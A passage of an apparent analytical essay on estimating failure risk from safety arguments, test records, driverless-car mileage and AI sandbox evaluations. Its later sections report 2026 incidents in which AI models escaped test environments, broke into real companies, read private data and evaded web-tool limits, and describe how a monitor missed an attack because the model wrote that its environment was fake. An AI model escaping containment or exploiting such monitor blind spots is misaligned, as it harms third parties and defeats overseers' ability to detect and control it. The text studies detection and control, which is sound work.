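A developer could object that the 0.1% and the 1% are guesses, and that a careful calculation shouldn't be replaced with a figure that depends on them. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that accurate values are rarely available, and wrote that people had very little idea of the chance of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider if the safety arguments were flawed. The table shows how much the answer changes with different guesses, for a safety case with a claimed probability of one in a billion.

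| Chance of a flaw | 10% chance of failure given a flaw | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

Even the most favourable guesses give a risk about 100 times the claimed figure. Leaving out the possibility of a flaw means guessing that it adds no risk, which is harder to defend than any number in the table. If the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, the chance of failure given a flaw would have to be below one in a million to add less than one in a billion to the total risk. A developer who believes the chance is that low should explain why.

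Some decisions also have to be made before better numbers are available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to draw on. Doing nothing has risks too, so decision-makers have to use rough expert judgements. A laboratory deciding whether to start a run is in a similar position.

Ord and colleagues gave some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The 1999 collider analysis also had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. For verified software, *Vero*'s nine projects out of 43 suggest that 0.1% is optimistic, although many specification defects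 would not let an agent through a barrier.

Ord and colleagues also applied the argument to their own paper. In their main example, a claimed probability of one in a billion becomes about one in a million after allowing for a possible flaw in the argument behind it. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the original figure should stand, the average is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the claimed probability.

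These replies justify rejecting an unqualified claim of one in a billion, but 1 in 100,000 is still not a measured value. The entries in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. A laboratory can use the formula to see that it should spend its next month looking for flaws instead of improving the calculation, but it needs other evidence to decide which row and column apply to it.

### Testing the assumptions

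Tests can provide some of that evidence if they target the assumptions behind the proof. Testing what the proof already covers is much less useful, because those tests should find no errors if the proof is sound.

Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the surrounding code, the specification and the verification tools, but not the verified code itself. It tested the surrounding code by simulating duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and misleading errors from the operating system. It tested the specification by deliberately breaking the program and looking for changes that did not make the proof fail. Changing seven lines disabled a server's protection against repeated requests, and the proof still went through. It tested the tools by giving them problems that should have made verification fail. The toolkit detected 13 of the 16 known bugs, but Fonseca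 and colleagues had designed it after finding them, so it might do less well on a new system.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes another way to look for a mismatch between a running system and its proved specification, which is to give both the same random inputs. Within the first 188 inputs, the comparison exposed a defect that ordinary tests had missed, at the boundary between two subsystems. The full set of more than 70,000 inputs showed no remaining disagreement.

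A moderate number of tests can greatly reduce the estimated risk from a flaw. In the earlier example, suppose testers make 460 realistic, independent attempts to get through the barrier, and all fail. If a flaw let 1% of attempts through, the chance of this result would be 0.99^460, or about 1%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of such a flaw drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Without the proof, the same 460 attempts would show only that fewer than 1 in 100 succeed, with 99% confidence.

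The tests also remove the need to guess how often a flaw would cause a failure. If a flaw lets through a fraction f of attempts, the risk it adds after 460 failed attempts is about

0.001 × f × (1 − f)^460.

A larger f makes the flaw more dangerous but also easier to detect. The expression has a maximum of about 1 in 1.2 million, when f is 1/461. If the 0.1% chance of a flaw is right, the risk on the next attempt is therefore no higher than that, whatever the true value of f. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses the same worst-case reasoning for a reactor protection system.

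The calculation assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the agent's. If a gap opens only after a sequence of actions that no tester considered, the 460 attempts provide no evidence about it, and the risk from an agent that thinks of the sequence stays at 1 in 1,000. As with the two-channel sandbox, the testers need to be at least as good as the agent at finding gaps, and someone has to inspect the live configuration.

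The results also apply only to the system as tested. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests for every change to its code. According to seL4's notes, its July 2026 release fixed several issues that developers had found while extending the proofs to new configurations. Bhargavan's team requires a fresh proof before it accepts a change to verified code. A new driver or network setting can break an assumption without changing the verified code, so a laboratory has to recheck the assumptions even when the proof still holds.

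## Driverless cars and records that go out of date

A driverless car builds up its record while its developers update the software, install it in new vehicles and use it in new cities. The record matters more than a reactor protection system's does, because machine-learned software does much of the driving and engineers cannot yet prove such software correct.

### How many miles would be enough

In 2013, 32,719 people died in traffic crashes in the United States, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

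They treated each mile as an independent trial, so the zero-failure bound from the flight-software case applies. At the human death rate of 0.0000000109 per mile, 95% confidence requires a distance of

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles by the end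 of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that their cars are safe through test driving alone.

### What the record shows now

Google's project became Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, and the company put the total at over 270 million three months later. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, whoever was at fault.

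The result for injuries is statistically solid. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. With 185 crashes, Waymo's measured rate could be off by about 14% in either direction by chance, which is far too little to explain a reduction of 82%. Waymo analyses its own data, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash reports.

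Deaths are harder to test, because human drivers would cause only about three in the 270 million miles Waymo has driven. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it does not mean Waymo has passed RAND's test, because Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The human death rate also comes from all American roads, whereas Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped.

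The calculation also assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles. In an email quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that RAND's argument needs both the car and the way people use it to stay the same. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, moving its sixth-generation system to a new model of car, and planning driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Freeways have no intersections, so a good record on city streets is weaker evidence of safety on freeways.

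An earlier study found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes over their first 7.1 million miles, and the figure is now 82%. This is good evidence that years of updates have not made the cars much worse on average. However, a total for the whole fleet can hide one bad release. If a faulty version had driven five million miles with twice the usual injury rate, it would have added only three or four crashes to the 185. A fault that caused one death every 50 million miles would probably not have shown up in that distance.

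### Prior evidence and the cost of one death

A developer that knows something about a car's design should need fewer miles than RAND's calculation requires. In a 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate how many fewer.

In the reactor case, the assessor started with a belief that the system had no faults. No car can be perfectly safe, since a tyre can burst at high speed, so Zhao and colleagues started instead with a belief θ that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. In their example, the goal is to be 100 times as safe as human drivers. Simulations could support such a belief, and so could a simple safety monitor that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify a simple monitor by conventional methods. After n miles without a death, confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

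θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to be 95% confident that they match human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

Suppose a car kills someone, investigators find no design fault, and the company blames bad luck and asks to continue testing. The table shows the total distance, calculated by the same method, that would restore 95% confidence.

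| Prior belief that the cars meet the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (RAND's method) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

The death raises RAND's figure by about 60%, but it raises the distance more than twentyfold for the assessor with the strongest belief, because that assessor said that the cars probably meet the goal but not by how much. In the worst case, any car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues thought possible. A death is far less likely in such a car than in one slightly worse than a human driver, so it counts heavily against the belief that the cars meet the goal.

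If an assessor could also show that the cars are no safer than the goal, they would need about 500 million miles after a death instead of 1.6 billion. This limit on how safe the cars can be would help their developer because it makes one death compatible with a good design. A developer should therefore state before testing how many failures it would expect from a system that works as intended.

### Claiming only the next stretch

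A regulator deciding whether to allow a test fleet on the road needs to know whether the fleet will probably get through the next few months without an accident, not what its death rate is. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, showed how each accident-free period of operation can justify a longer one.

Their formula extends the forecast from the reactor case, where q is the prior belief that the system has no faults and u the chance that a faulty system would have survived the record so far. If the next stretch is k times as long as that record, the chance that it will also be clean is

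(q + (1 − q)u^(k+1)) / (q + (1 − q)u).

As before, the assessor uses the least favourable value of u. The table shows how large q must be for different claims.

| Length of the next stretch | q for a 90% chance of no accident | q for 95% | q for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the record so far | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal to the record | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times the record | 80% | 90% | 98% |
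| 10 times the record | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times the record | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The clean record provides much of the confidence about a short stretch, but when the stretch is 100 times as long as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior belief.

Bishop and colleagues' main example is a fleet of driverless cars being tested on public roads. Laboratory tests, simulations and closed-track driving have made the developer 80% confident that the cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. The developer wants a 90% chance of no accident in each new stretch of driving. According to the table, 80% confidence allows each stretch to be three times as long as the whole record so far. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

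| Month | Cars on the road | Car-months driven by the end | Car-months allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last another 4.3 months. The table strictly applies only if the developer believes the cars have no faults, but the developer believes only that accidents are very rare. This makes little difference for a small fleet, because accidents at the claimed rate would add at most one percentage point to the risk over the first 100 car-months.

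The system has no accident-free record before its first month, so the worst-case chance of getting through that month without an accident is only 80%. This is a good reason to start with one car. The risks of later stretches do not simply add up, though, because a system without faults never causes an accident. The chance of an accident at any point in the first 100 car-months is therefore at most about 21%, however many stretches the developer divides them into.

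The method gives a regulator a useful answer after 130,000 kilometres instead of 275 million miles because it supports a much weaker claim. Even a car considerably more dangerous than a human driver would probably get through the next 390,000 kilometres without killing anyone, so approving a test fleet this way does not show that the cars are safe enough to sell.

The 80% figure also needs good evidence. Bishop and colleagues described two expensively tested systems that had very high failure rates. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

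A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, and a record of t months supports only another (√(k + 1) − 1)t months. With k = 3, the fleet can run for as long again as it already has. With k = 5, five years of production support about another 7.2 years, but opening a second identical factory then reduces this to 5.8 years. Likewise, an AI company would use up its allowance sooner if its users doubled their use of an agent.

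As in the reactor case, a single failure invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues considered this reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is alarming if the target is one per 100 million kilometres. But even acceptably safe cars will have accidents over the life of a large fleet, so the method eventually stops working. A record of accident-free driving in summer also cannot support a claim about safety in winter.

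### How much of the record a new version inherits

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, thought this rule discards useful evidence, because small changes seldom ruin a reliable system. They proposed keeping the old record but including a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one.

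The strength of the evidence for that probability depends on the type of change. Adding an independent monitor to an existing system gives very strong evidence, because the new system can fail only on demands where the old one would also fail, unless the monitor interferes with it. Fixing a known fault gives good but weaker evidence, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Using a better development process gives the weakest evidence. It produces better systems on average, but the new system may be unusually bad for its process, or the old one unusually good.

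In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues calculated how much confidence in an old protection system can carry over to its replacement. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its worst-case chance of failing on the next demand is about 1 in 9, because it might fail every time if either belief is wrong. After ten demands without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to 1 in 195, and after 1,000 it falls to 1 in 960.

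The figure for the new system never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many more demands it handles. The assessor has said only that the new system is no worse than the old one, and that the old one is no worse than 1 in 1,000, so both could be exactly that bad. If the assessor can also give the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, the figure for the new one falls to 1 in 27,000 after 10,000 demands without a failure.

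Littlewood and colleagues showed that using the old system's estimated distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. This is because an improvement might turn a bad system, which tests would soon expose, into a mediocre one that passes them. In one of their examples, 100,000 failure-free demands support a worst-case failure rate of about 1 in 38,000, but an assessor who reused the old distribution would calculate 1 in 112,000.

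Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to driverless cars. An old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Given that record, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car met its engineering goal can be 95% confident that it is as safe as human drivers. The table, calculated with the paper's formula, shows how confident the assessor can be in a new version before it has driven any miles.

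| Probability that the new version is no worse | Confidence after 69 million old miles | Highest confidence that any number of old miles can give |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 99% | 94% | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 74% | 77% |

The old record can remove doubt about the old version, but it cannot remove doubt about the change. If φ is the probability that the new version is no worse, the highest possible confidence is roughly

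1 − (1 − φ)/θ.

A developer that is 95% sure an update is no worse than the old version therefore cannot claim 95% confidence in the new version without driving it. To get back to 95%, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles if φ is 99%, and about 170 million if φ is 80%. The second figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor had a 90% belief that the old version met the goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor who has direct evidence about the new version's design may do better to start again from that evidence.

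If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, or 10% in this example, the old record supports no confidence in the new version.

### AI models that last a few months

An AI company may change a barrier, the model behind it, or both. Changing only the model resembles moving a car to a new city, because the barrier stays the same but the demands on it change. Littlewood and colleagues noted that their mathematics also covers an old system in new surroundings, provided these are no more demanding than the old ones. Engineers wrongly assumed this when they reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 in Ariane 5.

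With AI models, the assumption is often implausible from the start, because developers try to make each model more capable than the last. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but two later models did in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Suppose a sandbox has an 80% chance of having no gap, a 10% chance of having a gap that the current model would find, and a 10% chance of having one that only its successor would find. A long clean record with the current model rules out the first kind of gap but not the second, because the current model would have left the same record whether or not the second kind existed. The chance that the sandbox has no gap rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the successor has an 11% chance of finding a way out. The formula for cars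 also gives 89% when θ and φ are both 90%.

Newer models may be better behaved and try to escape less often, which could lower the risk per run. But they may also succeed more often when they try, so the developer has to measure attempts and successes separately. If the old model tries to escape in 1 in 100 runs and succeeds in 1 in 1,000 attempts, containment fails in 1 in 100,000 runs. If the new model tries in only 1 in 1,000 runs but succeeds in 1 in 10 attempts, containment fails in 1 in 10,000 runs, which is ten times as often.

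A record carries over more safely from harder conditions to easier ones. Salako and colleagues give the example of a stress test in which difficult demands are more common than in normal use. If a laboratory instructs a new model to escape, gives it plenty of time and turns off its safeguards, a barrier that holds will probably also hold when the same model does ordinary work. The laboratory must still allow for some doubt, because a model pursuing its own plan might try something the instructed model did not.

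For everything else, a new model starts with an empty record. Suppose a laboratory replaces its model every four months and its barrier faces 1,000 demands a month. If the laboratory counts only the current model's demands, it will never have more than 4,000, so even a record with no failures can't show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,300.

Bootstrapping makes better use of such a short period. A laboratory that is 80% sure its sandbox has no gap could give the new model 100 demands, then 300, then 1,200, with at least a 90% chance that each stretch after the first will be clean. The 80% must come from evidence about how the sandbox is built, such as an inspection that found no network connection, because that evidence also applies to the new model. The laboratory cannot reuse confidence that came from the old model's clean record.

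## Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

The calculations in the earlier cases mostly assume that somebody notices a failure when it happens. That is reasonable for a reactor test with a known correct answer, or for a fatal car crash. But an AI agent that escapes through an open network path may leave no trace except a few lines in a transcript that nobody has read. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its past transcripts for such cases, and its first search missed one.

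### What Anthropic searched and what it claimed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

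*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic counted these six runs as three incidents because Claude had attacked the same company in four of them. That company shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had known that the machines were online.

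The July scan relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found in it a fourth incident from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. After trying to give up seven more times, the model found a route to the internet, took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies Irregular as the builder of this exercise too.

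Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it explained on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These included transcripts from training environments, from subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task), and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.

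| Published | Records searched | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 cybersecurity runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| 31 August | Recent internal evaluations of unreleased models | No model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox |
| 9 September | The set missed in July | A fourth incident, in one run |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

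The August claim comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The claim covers only evaluations run in Anthropic's own sandbox software, not those in the partner-built environments where the incidents happened. Models had used several misconfigurations in the internal sandboxes but had not compromised any outside system.

The September claim does not rule out milder failures, and a month later Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than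 the four incidents, so the September claim can still be true. But an agent that gets past a limit on its web tool has still crossed a barrier, so there were more than four containment failures.

A laboratory that reports only failures above a severity threshold should define that threshold before it searches. If it decides afterwards which cases are similar to the known ones, a reader cannot tell how much that decision affected the count.

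### Who else might have noticed

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, whose security systems removed it within an hour, but Anthropic learned of that incident only from its own transcripts.

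Two cases provide little evidence about how often victims notice. If each victim has a probability v of noticing, the chance that neither does is (1 − v)², which is 5% when v is 78%. The evidence is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with more than three-quarters of victims noticing. It is also compatible with none noticing, so a laboratory has no good reason to conclude from a lack of complaints that no containment failure occurred.

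Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, reported a similar case involving Google's Gemini model, which broke into three companies in May during an exercise run by Irregular. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and internet access was available by mistake. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found credentials in a public repository. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. Irregular attributed the incidents to the same security issues that had affected other laboratories' models.

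Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. For about seven weeks, an outsider could not have told from Google's silence whether it had had any incidents. But they could have raised their estimate of the chance of an incident at any laboratory that used the same partner, because whatever opened one company's test environments was likely to have opened others.

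METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Its agreement gives it access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of late November, METR had not listed a report on the incidents among its updates. Anthropic discovered the missing set of transcripts while preparing for the investigation.

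### Why three in 141,006 is not an escape rate

Dividing the three incidents by the 141,006 runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents gives 1 in 23,500. The September totals of four incidents in 481 million transcripts give 1 in 120 million. The wider search found one more incident but lowered the apparent rate by a factor of about 2,500, although nothing about the models or the barriers had changed. Most of the extra transcripts came from work with little opportunity for this kind of failure, and one run can produce several transcripts if its agent starts subagents.

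A useful failure rate would count only runs in which the model could have escaped and had a reason to try. Anthropic said most of its cybersecurity evaluations had no internet connection, so runs in which the model could have escaped were probably a small part of the total. In many of those, the model would have had no reason to escape because it could reach and defeat its target as intended.

The rate of bad runs can be much higher when every run has internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise, and that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). If only 29 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had offered similar conditions, six bad runs would also be a rate of 21%.

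The exercises differed, so the true proportions may differ too. But a laboratory planning 1,000 runs with an open path would expect 0.04 failures at a rate of 1 in 23,500, and about 209 at AISI's rate.

One partner built the environments behind all four incidents, so the runs also shared a common cause. If such an environment is open and its fictional target shares a name with a real company, many runs may fail in the same way. The number of separately configured environments therefore matters more than the number of runs, as with the batches of agent runs in the flight-software case. Another partner's environments might produce anywhere from no failures to hundreds.

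Anthropic measured the behaviour of its models more directly by recreating the conditions. It put several models into simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures may be too high, because the automated auditor that ran the exercises was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic also did not know how often such conditions arise in real use. An overall failure rate needs both numbers:

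chance of a failure per run = chance of the conditions × chance of a failure given the conditions.

If the conditions arise in 1 run in 10,000 and the model causes a failure in 30% of those, the failure rate is about 1 in 33,000. If someone then misconfigures every environment, the conditions arise in every run and the failure rate rises to 30%, with no change in the model.

Even the outcome of a known run depends partly on chance. In one of the July incidents, the internal research model stopped attacking when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

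The count includes only the incidents Anthropic found. The July total left out the January incident, and the September total leaves out any incidents the larger scan missed.

### The chance that a search missed nothing

A search's sensitivity is its coverage times its detection rate. For Anthropic's September scan to find a failure, the relevant transcript had to be among the 481 million, the first stage had to pass it on, Claude had to recognise what it showed, and anyone who then checked the result had to agree. Even if these four steps succeeded 98%, 95%, 95% and 98% of the time, the sensitivity would be only about 87%.

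Human reviewers can also make mistakes. In separate work on training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

Suppose an assessor expects L failures in the records before the search, and that the actual number N follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. The chance of exactly n failures is

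P(N = n) = e^(−L) Lⁿ / n!.

If the search finds each failure independently with probability s, the chance that it finds all n is sⁿ. Adding up over every possible n gives the chance that it missed none:

Σ e^(−L) (Ls)ⁿ / n! = e^(−L) × e^(Ls) = e^(−L(1 − s)).

The exponent, L(1 − s), is the number of failures that the assessor should expect the search to miss.

| Failures expected beforehand | s = 50% | s = 75% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
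|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 29% | 61% | 95% |
| 20 | less than 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% | 82% |

An assessor who expects five failures can be only 61% confident that a search with 90% sensitivity missed nothing. To be 95% confident, they need a sensitivity of about 99%. A laboratory with poorly controlled environments should expect more failures than one with good barriers, so it needs a more sensitive search to support the same claim.

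The formula does not use the number of failures found. If L is known and failures are independent, that number gives no information about how many were missed. But nobody knows L precisely, so an assessor who expected one failure and found four should raise their estimate of L. A rough alternative is to estimate the number missed directly from the number found. If a search with sensitivity s finds k failures, it has probably missed about k(1 − s)/s. A search that finds four failures has therefore probably missed about 0.4 if its sensitivity is 90%, and about four if it is 50%.

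Real searches also tend to miss failures in groups. Suppose five incidents occurred. If the search has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it has a 59% chance of finding all five. If all five are in one set of transcripts that the search has a 10% chance of overlooking, it has a 90% chance of finding all five and a 10% chance of finding none. Anthropic's July scan missed a whole set of transcripts, so an assessor should take the possibility of another missing set seriously.

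### What finding four out of four proves

The September scan found all four known incidents again. This is evidence that the scan worked, but only weak evidence. If its sensitivity is s, the chance of finding four out of four is s⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that the scan's sensitivity is at least 47%. For an assessor who expected five failures, a sensitivity of 47% would give only a 7% chance that the scan missed no failures.

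Even 47% is more than the evidence supports, because the calculation treats the four incidents as a random sample of all the incidents the scan was meant to find. Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan, and anyone building such a search would naturally make sure it could find the known cases. Three of the four had also turned up in an earlier, quicker search, so they may be easier to find than average. All four involved a model attacking real systems during a hacking exercise, so they don't show how well the scan would recognise, for example, an agent that quietly copied files to an outside server during ordinary programming work.

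Counting the seven runs separately would raise the lower limit on sensitivity to 65%, but four of them were nearly identical. If the main danger is that a search overlooks a whole set of transcripts, each set counts as one trial. The four incidents come from two sets, the one that Anthropic searched in July and the one that it missed, and two successes out of two show only that the sensitivity is at least 22%.

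The scan's sensitivity could well be above 95%, since it covered a huge range of records and looked for fairly obvious signs. But the fact that it found the known incidents cannot establish this.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested several of its monitors on the three incidents from July. One is part of the offline monitoring described in its August risk report, in which an AI model reads transcripts after the event and a further filter checks whatever it flags. This monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

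Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor would have flagged the internal research model's incident when shown the reasoning, mainly because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, but did not flag it when shown only the actions. For these three incidents, the best approach would have been to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and follow up a flag from either run.

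Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggested that the research model's run may have looked like a normal exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow.

The September scan was a separate system, and it did find the Mythos 5 incident. But it also relied on an AI model's judgement, so it could share the weakness. A single average sensitivity would then be misleading. A search might find 99% of the incidents in which a model admits what it is doing, and hardly any in which the model has convinced itself that nothing is real. The second group may be large. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, every run in which a model did severe harm also contained a statement that something in the environment was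 fake. (An agent that alters its records creates a further problem, which arises in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.)

A monitor can reach high sensitivity by flagging almost everything. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse would have caught all three incidents, but they reacted to the exercise instructions before the model had done anything. Anthropic does not use them in security evaluations because they raise too many alarms. A false alarm rate of 0.1% across 481 million transcripts would leave 481,000 to check.

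### Planting known cases

A more reliable way to measure detection is to plant test cases in the records and count how many the search finds. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Software engineers have used the same idea, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults a review misses.

The number of planted cases needed comes from the same calculation used for the four known incidents. If the search finds all n planted cases, its sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. The table also shows how many cases a laboratory needs if the search misses one or two.

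| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Cases needed if the search finds all | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A company that can generate transcripts automatically could manage these numbers. If the search found all 59, the lower limit on its sensitivity would rise from 47% to 95%. For an assessor who expected five failures, the chance that the search missed none would then be at least 78%, instead of at least 7%.

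The planted cases have to resemble the failures that matter. Anthropic could adapt about 120 transcripts from its simulated exercises in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful while explaining that the situation was fake. It would first have to remove any signs of the simulation and add realistic network addresses, so that the transcripts fairly test both stages of the scan. The cases should also include ordinary programming and office work, since a search tested only on hacking exercises might miss failures elsewhere.

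The people and models running the search must not have information that identifies the planted cases. Otherwise, the test has the same defect as the four known incidents.

Planting a transcript in the collection tests detection but not coverage, because the planted transcript is by definition in the collection. To test coverage, the laboratory could run a harmless program that tries to contact a laboratory-owned server from every test environment, including those of outside partners. If the server receives a message but the search never finds the matching transcript, some records are missing. This test would probably have exposed the gap in Anthropic's July scan, and would also have shown that the environments were online.

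### Reading a random sample of the rest

A laboratory can also check the transcripts that the search did not flag. In Anthropic's case, the first stage set aside about 471.8 million. Suppose an auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction f of these, recognises every failure, and finds none. If there were D failures among them, the chance that all D escaped the sample would be about (1 − f)^D. For 95% confidence that there are fewer than D, this must be at most 5%, so

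f = 1 − 0.05^(1/D).

| To show that the first stage missed fewer than | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|
| 10,000 failures | 141,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 13.9 million |
| 10 | 122 million |
| 1 | 448 million |

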